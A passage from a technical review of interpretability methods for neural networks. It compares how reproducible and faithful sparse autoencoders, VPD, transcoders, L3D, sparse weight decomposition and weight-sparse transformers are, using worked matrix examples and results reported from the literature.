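The evidence is better for sparse autoencoders, the standard form of sparse dictionary learning. The directions they learn are called features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

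On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs, but few were close to this average. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to make up for their lower frequency.

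The unstable features, however, occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features described those of other runs almost as well as its own. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but described it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

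The same analysis would be possible for VPD. In the second layer of its language model, only 15 query subcomponents remain in use, so their write vectors span at most 15 of 768 dimensions. A random vector has a cosine of about 0.14 with a space of that size. If write vectors from a second run typically had a cosine of 0.9 with the first run's space, the two runs would have found essentially the same space and would differ only in how they divide it into subcomponents.

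Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a control that VPD lacks, training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although an automated test still rated the explanations of many features highly. So stability across seeds can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one even when the plausibility of explanations does not. VPD's baseline uses untrained subcomponents of a trained model. It shows that the decomposition learned something reproducible, but some of that reproducibility could come from fitting the same matrices in every run, and might also appear if their weights were random.

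### The same number of subcomponents

In a second test, Bushnaq and colleagues varied how many subcomponents VPD starts with. They used half, one, two and four times the original number, or between about 19,000 and 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as in use if an input needed it at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 given earlier for the main run uses a different definition, based on average importance.)

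All four runs used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, about a third of the smallest starting number and about 4 per cent of the largest, and left the rest unused. Reconstruction quality and the number of subcomponents needed per input also hardly changed. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew from about 4,000 to about 32,000, almost in proportion to the number available.

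This is good evidence against feature splitting. It is also expected in theory, since VPD must be able to remove unneeded subcomponents in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD.

A more direct check for splitting is to count, for each component in a small run, how many components in a large run have an output vector whose cosine similarity with its own is above 0.5. In per-layer transcoders, 57 per cent of the latents in the small version had more than one match in the large version. For VPD, the figure was 2.7 per cent between the smallest and largest runs.

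The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because a component without several matches may have exactly one or none, and only a single match shows that the larger run has found it again. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's subcomponents generally have low similarity across runs. If only 30 per cent of them had any match, then 2.7 per cent with several would mean that about one in eleven of the matched ones had split. The share with exactly one match would be more informative.

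The threshold is also quite loose. Three mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine above 0.5 with a fourth, so several components can match the same one without resembling each other. But if a component split evenly into four perpendicular parts, its cosine with each part would be exactly 0.5, and the parts would not be counted as matches. Bushnaq and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, so the broad difference from transcoders seems secure.

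Two runs can each keep 7,000 subcomponents in use without having any in common. The capacity test shows that VPD's losses, at one choice of coefficients, favour a particular number of subcomponents, but the seed test suggests that the losses don't determine which ones.

For autoencoders, agreement between runs tends to fall as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 per cent of features had a match in a second run with a dictionary of 512 features, but only 54.5 per cent did with 32,768. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30 per cent of features were shared across seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000. VPD might avoid this trend because the number of subcomponents it uses stays constant as capacity grows. Repeating the seed test at all four capacities would show whether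 it does.

### Should there be one right answer?

If a network has one true set of mechanisms and a method reliably finds it, different runs must agree, so many researchers treat agreement as a sign that a decomposition is real. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that interpretability research should prioritize consistency across runs, because results that change with the seed are hard to build on. They reach a consistency score of 0.80 for autoencoders on language model activations with a suitable architecture. In artificial data with known features, higher consistency correlated with better recovery of those features.

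But agreement between runs doesn't show that a method has found the network's mechanisms, because a rule that always makes the same arbitrary choice is also consistent. Singular value decomposition gives the same components on every run, apart from their signs, as long as the singular values differ. It would therefore get a perfect score in a seed test that allows for sign flips. Yet when applied to the earlier layer that stores three features in two units, it can return only two components, so it cannot give each feature its own.

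Bushnaq and colleagues say that components with the properties VPD aims for are strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. After the seed test, they suggest that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all mechanistically faithful. They consider consistency desirable but less important than faithfulness.

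Their main reason is degeneracy. Neural networks are easy to train partly because many different weight settings solve the same problem, and the search for a decomposition may also have many good solutions. This is only an analogy. The model's weights are fixed in the seed test, so the result depends on how many ways there are to split those weights, not on how many other weight settings could do the same job.

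Earlier sections gave exact examples of a space of faithful decompositions for small matrices. It is less clear that such a space explains why runs on the language model find different components. The difference is evidence for many faithful decompositions only if both runs are faithful, and VPD's main decomposition failed the harsher adversarial tests. The two runs might instead differ because each has its own errors.

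One could separate these explanations by improving the decompositions, for example with a stronger adversary or longer training, and checking whether different seeds then give more similar components. If agreement rose with robustness, the differences would mostly be errors. If it levelled off, a whole space of solutions would be much more plausible. In the autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share fell early in training but then stayed at about 8 per cent, even after ten billion tokens, so longer training alone may not be enough.

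### Counting every explanation of a small network

If a network is small enough, researchers can examine every candidate explanation instead of rerunning a method with different seeds to find them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested two common ways of explaining a network.

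The first way is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still computes XOR when the rest is removed. This search found 85 perfect circuits. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of which logic gates its neurons represent, or about 45,500 in total. The second way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps, including when someone changes those steps. With only two candidate algorithms, this search found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

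As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had a unique circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

These totals exaggerate the variety somewhat, because two circuits that differ in a single connection count separately. The criteria are also weaker than VPD's. A circuit passes if it still works after everything outside it is removed at once, which is the joint test that the lookup table also passes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a better criterion would require a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, which VPD's masks are meant to provide.

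A stricter criterion won't remove all the ambiguity. If a network computes XOR twice and caps the sum of the two results at 1, either half alone is a perfect circuit. VPD could also mark one half as partly needed and the other as unneeded, as with the redundant components A and B in the earlier example. Even a unique decomposition would leave open what the pieces mean, and most of the 45,500 explanations came from the different meanings the pieces could be given.

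Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, takes up this argument and asks how much the ambiguity matters to someone who must rely on an explanation. He searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform one task, identifying the recipient in sentences such as "John gave a drink to". He varied seven choices in the analysis, using only options from published implementations. Of the 15,840 resulting combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

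The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. When each circuit was summarised in a short standard statement, the behaviour was attributed to many components concentrated in early layers in 41 per cent of cases, and to a few in late layers in 28 per cent. Even among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs differed in whether early, middle or late layers mattered most.

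Mahale tested whether different circuits could be interchangeable descriptions of one computation, and found that their behaviour agreed hardly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is complete agreement). He also reports that circuits of equal size were more consistent than random ones, so they carry some information. The study covers a single model and task, and more than half of the usable circuits came from one of the four evaluation metrics.

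The random seed had almost no effect in this study, though it only determined which prompts Mahale used. The analyst's other choices mattered far more. VPD also requires many choices, including its loss coefficients, the batch size and the grouping setting α, and the published seed test varies none of them. Two research groups using VPD with different reasonable settings could well get results that differ more than the seed test suggests.

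### Is it enough that edits work?

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose take a similar position on autoencoders, whose features they call a "pragmatically useful decomposition". By this standard, VPD's low agreement between seeds would be harmless as long as each decomposition correctly predicted the effects of interventions.

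But which interventions? An earlier section described a matrix that feeds two ReLU neurons and has two splits that tie on all of VPD's losses when each input contains one feature:

W = (1, −1)ᵀ(1, 0) + (1, −1)ᵀ(0, −1)

W = (1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) + (0, 1)ᵀ(−1, 1).

The first split has one piece per feature, and the second has one piece per neuron. Feature 1 switches on neuron 1, and feature 2 switches on neuron 2. In both splits, an input with feature 1 needs only the first piece. For every input in the data, removing that piece has the same effect on the neurons' outputs in either split.

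Now suppose we want feature 1 to switch on neuron 2 instead. The obvious edit is to take the piece that feature 1 needs and replace its write vector with (0, 1). In the first split, this works perfectly, and feature 2 still switches on neuron 2 as before. In the second split, the edited matrix is

(0, 1)ᵀ(1, −1) + (0, 1)ᵀ(−1, 1) = 0,

so neither feature switches on anything. Two decompositions can therefore agree about every removal and disagree completely about a rewrite. The practical standard works only if we say which interventions we care about and test those.

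The emoticon edit from an earlier section is a rewrite of this kind. Its aim was to make the language model complete every emoticon with "o". The difficulty is that characters such as ":" and "=" have many other uses, so the edit has to depend on the context. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in an output matrix of the third layer's neurons that respond mainly to the first characters of emoticons. They chose one and replaced its write vector U:

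W → W − (U + αû)Vᵀ,

where û is the direction for "o" in the model's final output matrix, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. (The new write vector is −αû because of the negative activations mentioned earlier.)

They compared the result with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard technique that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. Their LoRA edits changed the same matrix and were trained on either 10 or 947 short passages. Each passage contained a token for which the chosen subcomponent is needed, with 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the prediction of "o" after that token and penalised changes to predictions elsewhere in the passage.

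| Compared with the manual edit | Side effects on the 20 tokens either side | Side effects across the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | Better trade-off | Worse trade-off |
| LoRA, 947 examples | Better trade-off | Better trade-off |

An edit must balance raising the probability of "o" against changing other predictions. The manual edit raised the probability of "o" where it should, a real success for an edit made without training, but ordinary training on 947 examples produced a better one. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and say they picked a favourable case. They think manual edits could still be useful when labelled examples are scarce or when people need to understand the edit. Their technique was the first they tried, and it did not account for how the new write vector would affect the model's last layer.

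The experiment is a weaker test of the decomposition than it might seem, because both the training examples and the measure of success depend on the chosen subcomponent. A token counts as a target if it requires that subcomponent, whether or not it is part of an emoticon. An emoticon that doesn't require the subcomponent counts as ordinary text, so changing its completion to "o" would count as a side effect, even though the aim was to change every emoticon. Scoring the edits on emoticons that people had labelled independently would avoid this problem.

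The edit also discards the original write vector, so its success mainly shows that the read vector picks out emoticons. One could get such a vector without decomposition by training a linear classifier to recognise emoticons from the activations entering the matrix, then pair it with the same direction for "o". If this edit worked equally well, the experiment would show that the model represents emoticons in a recognisable direction, but not that VPD had divided the weights correctly.

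The edit used one subcomponent from one decomposition, so it doesn't show whether runs agree. A different seed might produce six other emoticon subcomponents, or combine emoticons with some other use of the colon. Coarser conclusions may be more stable than individual components. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, reports that features differed between autoencoder seeds, while the location of causal effects stayed stable across seeds of the physics networks. However, these two results come from varying different things.

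For VPD, one could decompose the language model with several seeds and ask someone to make the same emoticon edit in each decomposition, without seeing the others. If the edited models behaved alike, the low similarity of their components would matter much less for editing. If some edits worked and others damaged the model's output on unrelated text, as in the two splits of W, passing VPD's removal tests would not be enough to show that a decomposition is suitable for editing.

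## Other ways to avoid depending on neuron coordinates

APD, SPD and VPD choose their pieces mainly by what the network needs to process each input, and different runs can satisfy that criterion with different pieces. Other methods split products of weight matrices, split gradients, replace a layer with a wider one, or train the network so that people can interpret its individual weights directly. These methods define their units differently and leave different ambiguities.

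### Singular vectors of a product

An attention head's scores depend on its query and key weights only through the product W_QᵀW_K, which stays the same under every change of coordinates inside the head. Singular value decomposition splits this product into perpendicular rank-one pieces, which are unique if the singular values all differ. The decomposition requires no dataset, loss coefficient or random seed. Rotating the residual stream rotates the singular vectors with it.

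*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of this kind. Franco and Crovella (2024) use singular vectors to trace query-key computations. Xue and Andrzejak (2026) split the matrices of neuron layers and score each piece by how strongly the input activates it and how much it supports a chosen next token. A small set of top-scoring pieces can recover the prediction.

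The pieces are unique only because they must be perpendicular, and there is no obvious reason for a trained network's mechanisms to be perpendicular. As earlier sections showed, there can also be too few pieces to separate features in superposition.

Rotary position encoding adds a difficulty, because the product becomes W_QᵀRW_K, with a different rotation R for every distance between positions. Suppose a head has two dimensions and W_Q and W_K both equal diag(2, 1). At distance zero the product is diag(4, 1), and its pieces lie along the axes. At a distance where R turns vectors by 90 degrees, the product has the rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). Both singular values are 2, so the pieces can lie along any pair of perpendicular directions. VPD keeps the same read vectors at every distance, and only the strength of their interaction changes.

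### Large weights that do nothing useful

Even an invariant product can be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices to get virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one token, position or feature on another. For example, multiplying the matrix that embeds tokens by the one that produces predictions shows how much each token directly raises the score of every possible next token.

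These products don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. The model has no normalisation, so any invertible change of those coordinates is a symmetry, and the change cancels in every product. The vocabulary fixes the input and output tokens. Only the features of the neuron layer are open to dispute, because Turner and colleagues got them from a transcoder.

But the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to the next token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference weights. They are irrelevant or harmful connections that exist because the model has to fit too many connections into too few dimensions. The table from tokens to next tokens has 4,096² (about 16.8 million) entries, but two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total determine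 all of them, so training can't set each entry separately.

Turner and colleagues judge a virtual weight by two measures. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far it moves the predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)],

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all next tokens, and the variance uses the model's own probabilities p. A weight that adds 2 to the score of a token with probability 0.3 contributes 0.42 on that input. If the token's probability is 0.0001, the same weight contributes only 0.0002. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but ineffective, because other parts of the model reliably vote the token down.

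Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those of middling effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones. Size was still sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to sensible continuations.

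The remaining model is still hard to read. Writing out all the products turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, and 47.6 per cent of a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but that is still nearly three times the original model's parameter count. They suspect that a better set of units would help more than a better filter. They also expect products of APD or VPD components to show similar interference, so using parameter components as the units would not remove the problem.

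### Splitting gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split gradients rather than the weights themselves. Their method, L3D, works as follows:

1. Take an input and the output that the network gives for some other, randomly chosen input.
2. Calculate the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to all the weights.
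3. Learn a list of low-rank directions in parameter space, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild each gradient.

L3D again uses sparsity across data to determine the directions, but applies it to the effects of small weight changes. This removes one ambiguity in VPD, because a direction that changes no output contributes to no gradient, so including it doesn't lower the loss. For example, if a feature never occurs in the data, L3D can leave out the weights that read it, whereas VPD must assign them to components because its components must sum to the original matrix. The drawback is that L3D's directions don't add up to the network.

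Chrisman and colleagues note that the sign of a direction is arbitrary. They fix each direction's length at 1 and choose the number of directions, their rank and the share that may be active. For the comparison output, they considered a uniform output and the average output before settling on the output for a random example.

L3D also depends on the scale of the neurons. In the two-neuron network, rescaling neuron 1 by 10 changes the gradient for its incoming and outgoing weights from (1, 2) to (0.1, 20). A direction that transformed like the weights would instead become (10, 0.2), which mostly changes the incoming weight rather than the outgoing one. The difference is harmless here because both directions affect only neuron 1, but in a circuit with several neurons, rescaling one would change how much a step along the direction affects each neuron.

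L3D works well on small networks. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, it found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 per cent. Another network computed ten weighted sums of ten inputs through five hidden units, so its circuits had to share weights. L3D found one direction per input, and the coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues read from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92).

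A third test shows that the gradients may contain little information about rank. Thirty inputs came in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were always active together, so each group should form one circuit of rank five. L3D recovered the groups, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones.

For one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, L3D used 100 directions and had a reconstruction error of 40 per cent. Many directions were still easy to interpret. One, for instance, mattered at the word "Thank" when the next word was "you". Chrisman and colleagues did little tuning, so more of it might reduce the error considerably. A more basic worry, which they share, is that gradients describe only small changes. APD's attributions have the same weakness.

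### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

A transcoder, the wide replacement layer from the previous section, avoids the original neurons altogether because it only has to reproduce their layer's outputs. Reordering the neurons, rescaling them, or applying one of the hidden symmetries of ReLU networks doesn't change those outputs, so it doesn't affect what the transcoder has to learn.

This removes information about the computation as well as notation. Two networks in an earlier section use different neurons to compute the absolute value of x between −10 and 10. A transcoder would have the same training data for either one, so its units couldn't show which computation the network uses. The transcoder's units also have their own order and scale, and they vary with the seed and the number of units available, as the previous section described.

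Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four neuron layers of their language model at once and measuring the increase in prediction loss. With standard training, VPD needed fewer active parts for the same loss. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per reconstructed layer, or the total number of parameters in use.

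The comparison favours VPD, however, because VPD trains on the model's final output, which is also what the test measures, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the final output, in three set-ups. In the first, each transcoder receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. In the second, each receives the original model's activations. In the third, only one layer is replaced at a time. They tested every transcoder in all three set-ups.

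| Increase in loss | Same set-up as in training | Different set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders, original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD when training and testing conditions match, but transcoders can fail badly when they don't. An increase of 3 in loss divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 20, compared with 1.5 for an increase of 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on inputs with errors learn to compensate for those errors as well as imitate the original layers.

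VPD's steadiness is an advantage for anyone who wants to study a layer both alone and in combination with others. But using the original weights is only part of the reason for it. VPD also trains with random selections of masked matrices, so its training conditions resemble those of all three tests. A transcoder trained on a random mixture of the set-ups would be a fairer comparison.

The two methods are closer on interpretability. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts that activate a unit, plus one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they discarded importances below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on local activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

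### What sparsity does to coordinates

Other methods make the weights themselves sparse, meaning that most of them are zero. This picks out a coordinate system, because mixing coordinates usually turns zeros into nonzero numbers. For example, the vector (1, 0) has one nonzero entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has two.

If an invertible matrix Q keeps every vector as sparse as before, it can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a nonzero number. Q must send a vector with a single nonzero entry to another such vector, so each column of Q has exactly one nonzero entry. These entries lie in different rows because Q is invertible.

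How much symmetry this removes depends on the part of the network. Inside an attention head without rotary encoding, the weights allow any invertible change of coordinates, and this narrows it to reordering and rescaling. In a residual stream with RMS normalisation and the gains folded into the weights, only reordering and sign flips remain, because the change must also preserve length. For ReLU neurons it removes nothing, since the nonlinearity already allows only reordering and positive rescaling.

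Yan and colleagues apply sparsity to an existing network. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B may have only K nonzero entries between them. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. SWD normally chooses the entries to minimise the error on a sample of real activations h:

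E‖hW − hAB‖².

The 2×2 identity matrix shows how this differs from VPD's minimality. The split along the axes needs four nonzero entries in total, the slanted split from an earlier section needs six, and the split turned by 45 degrees needs eight. If SWD is limited to four, it must split along the axes whatever the data, because it counts nonzero entries in the neuron coordinates. VPD's minimality depends on the data, so it would favor the turned split if the inputs lay on the diagonals.

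For GPT-2's neuron layers, SWD's use of sparse units is reasonable on one side of the output matrix, where the coordinates are neurons. On the other side, the coordinates are the axes of the residual stream, and almost any rotation of the stream would make the sparse units dense without changing the model's behaviour. SWD therefore depends more on coordinates than VPD does. One could test whether the original axes matter by factoring a rotated copy of GPT-2 with the same budget. If the error were no larger, the original axes would have no special role.

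Sparsity doesn't always give a single answer even in fixed coordinates. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has two equally sparse splits:

(1, 0)ᵀ(1, 1) + (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1)

(1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (1, 1)ᵀ(0, 1).

Both use five nonzero entries, and no split uses fewer. Yan and colleagues state that their units are not unique and can depend on the objective, the data, the starting point and the budget. They cite theory showing that a sparse factorisation is unique only under extra conditions, and even then only up to reordering and rescaling.

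On one matrix of GPT-2, SWD reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and other trained methods needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also looked for circuits for four simple tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun. SWD's circuits needed fewer active connections than those of a transcoder or a modified VPD to preserve the same behaviour. Yan and colleagues modified VPD to match local activations because the original version never reached the required accuracy on a single matrix, so the comparison does not directly test the method that Bushnaq and colleagues used.

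Counting connections also favours SWD by design, because a dense rank-one piece of this matrix always has 3,840 connections, however simple its role. Exact splits by singular vectors and by random perpendicular directions also needed more connections than SWD, so splitting a matrix isn't enough to get a sparse circuit. This result doesn't show that sparse units are closer to the network's mechanisms.

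SWD loses parameter faithfulness in return. With three quarters of the entries removed, AB differed from W by 41.5 per cent of W's length when SWD used activations in the fit, and by 36.6 per cent when it fitted only the weights. The version fitted to activations still predicted text better. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2, the loss was 3.90, and retraining the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. The retrained network may be useful, but its weights no longer come only from factoring the original ones.

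### Training networks with readable weights

The most direct way to use sparsity is to impose it during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss, and removing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

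Training a sparse model changes the network instead of explaining one that already exists, and Yan and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with an existing dense model, using linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. This might help to explain the dense model, but the bridges must then be checked too. Turner and colleagues mention a replication by Drori (2026), which found that small, readable circuits in sparse models can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

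Can people read the single weights that remain? Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this in July 2026 on random samples of nonzero weights from neuron layers:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure how much the predictions change at each position in a text.
2. Show a language model the passages where they change most, and ask for a short Python function that identifies such positions. Repeat this to get up to 100 candidates.
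3. Keep the weight at zero except where the function returns true, and measure how much of the lost performance comes back. This share is the recovery.
4. Do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function returns false. This share is the inverse.

A function passes if it has a recovery of at least 75 per cent and an inverse of at most 25 per cent, and returns true at no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes descriptions such as "everywhere". A random function that is true half the time would score about 50 per cent on both measures and fail. For one weight in the model trained on Python code, a function that checks for the words "import" and "from" passed with a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of zero.

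Setting a weight to zero has the same effect before and after neurons are reordered or rescaled, so the test is unaffected by these symmetries, which sparsity does not remove. In the two-neuron network, removing neuron 1's incoming weight eliminates the first output whether the weight was 2 or 20. Rotating the residual stream still affects the test because it replaces each weight with a mixture of others.

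| Share of sampled nonzero weights that pass | Text used to write the function | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense model, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

To pass the strict test, a weight must have a reliably high average score over ten further text samples. The abstract says that 12 to 31 per cent of weights have a single short description that identifies their use, but this range matches none of these columns. The sparse models do better than the dense ones in every column, and the ratio is largest on the strict test, where the sparse story model's share is about six times the dense one's. The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture.

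The percentages are less reliable. They changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the functions, although the ranking of the four networks stayed the same. They also depend on what the functions can express. For one weight, which discourages the model from closing a quotation too early, functions that could look only at the current token scored −0.98, but functions that could look back eight tokens reached 0.83. More flexible functions might well make more weights readable, including some in dense models.

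Describing single weights can also give a more detailed account of a neuron's role than labelling the whole neuron. In the Python model, one neuron responds to numbers, and several of its nine nonzero incoming weights respond to numbers of different lengths. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a passing function describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in the best result on the strict test, 85 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights have no reliable short description.
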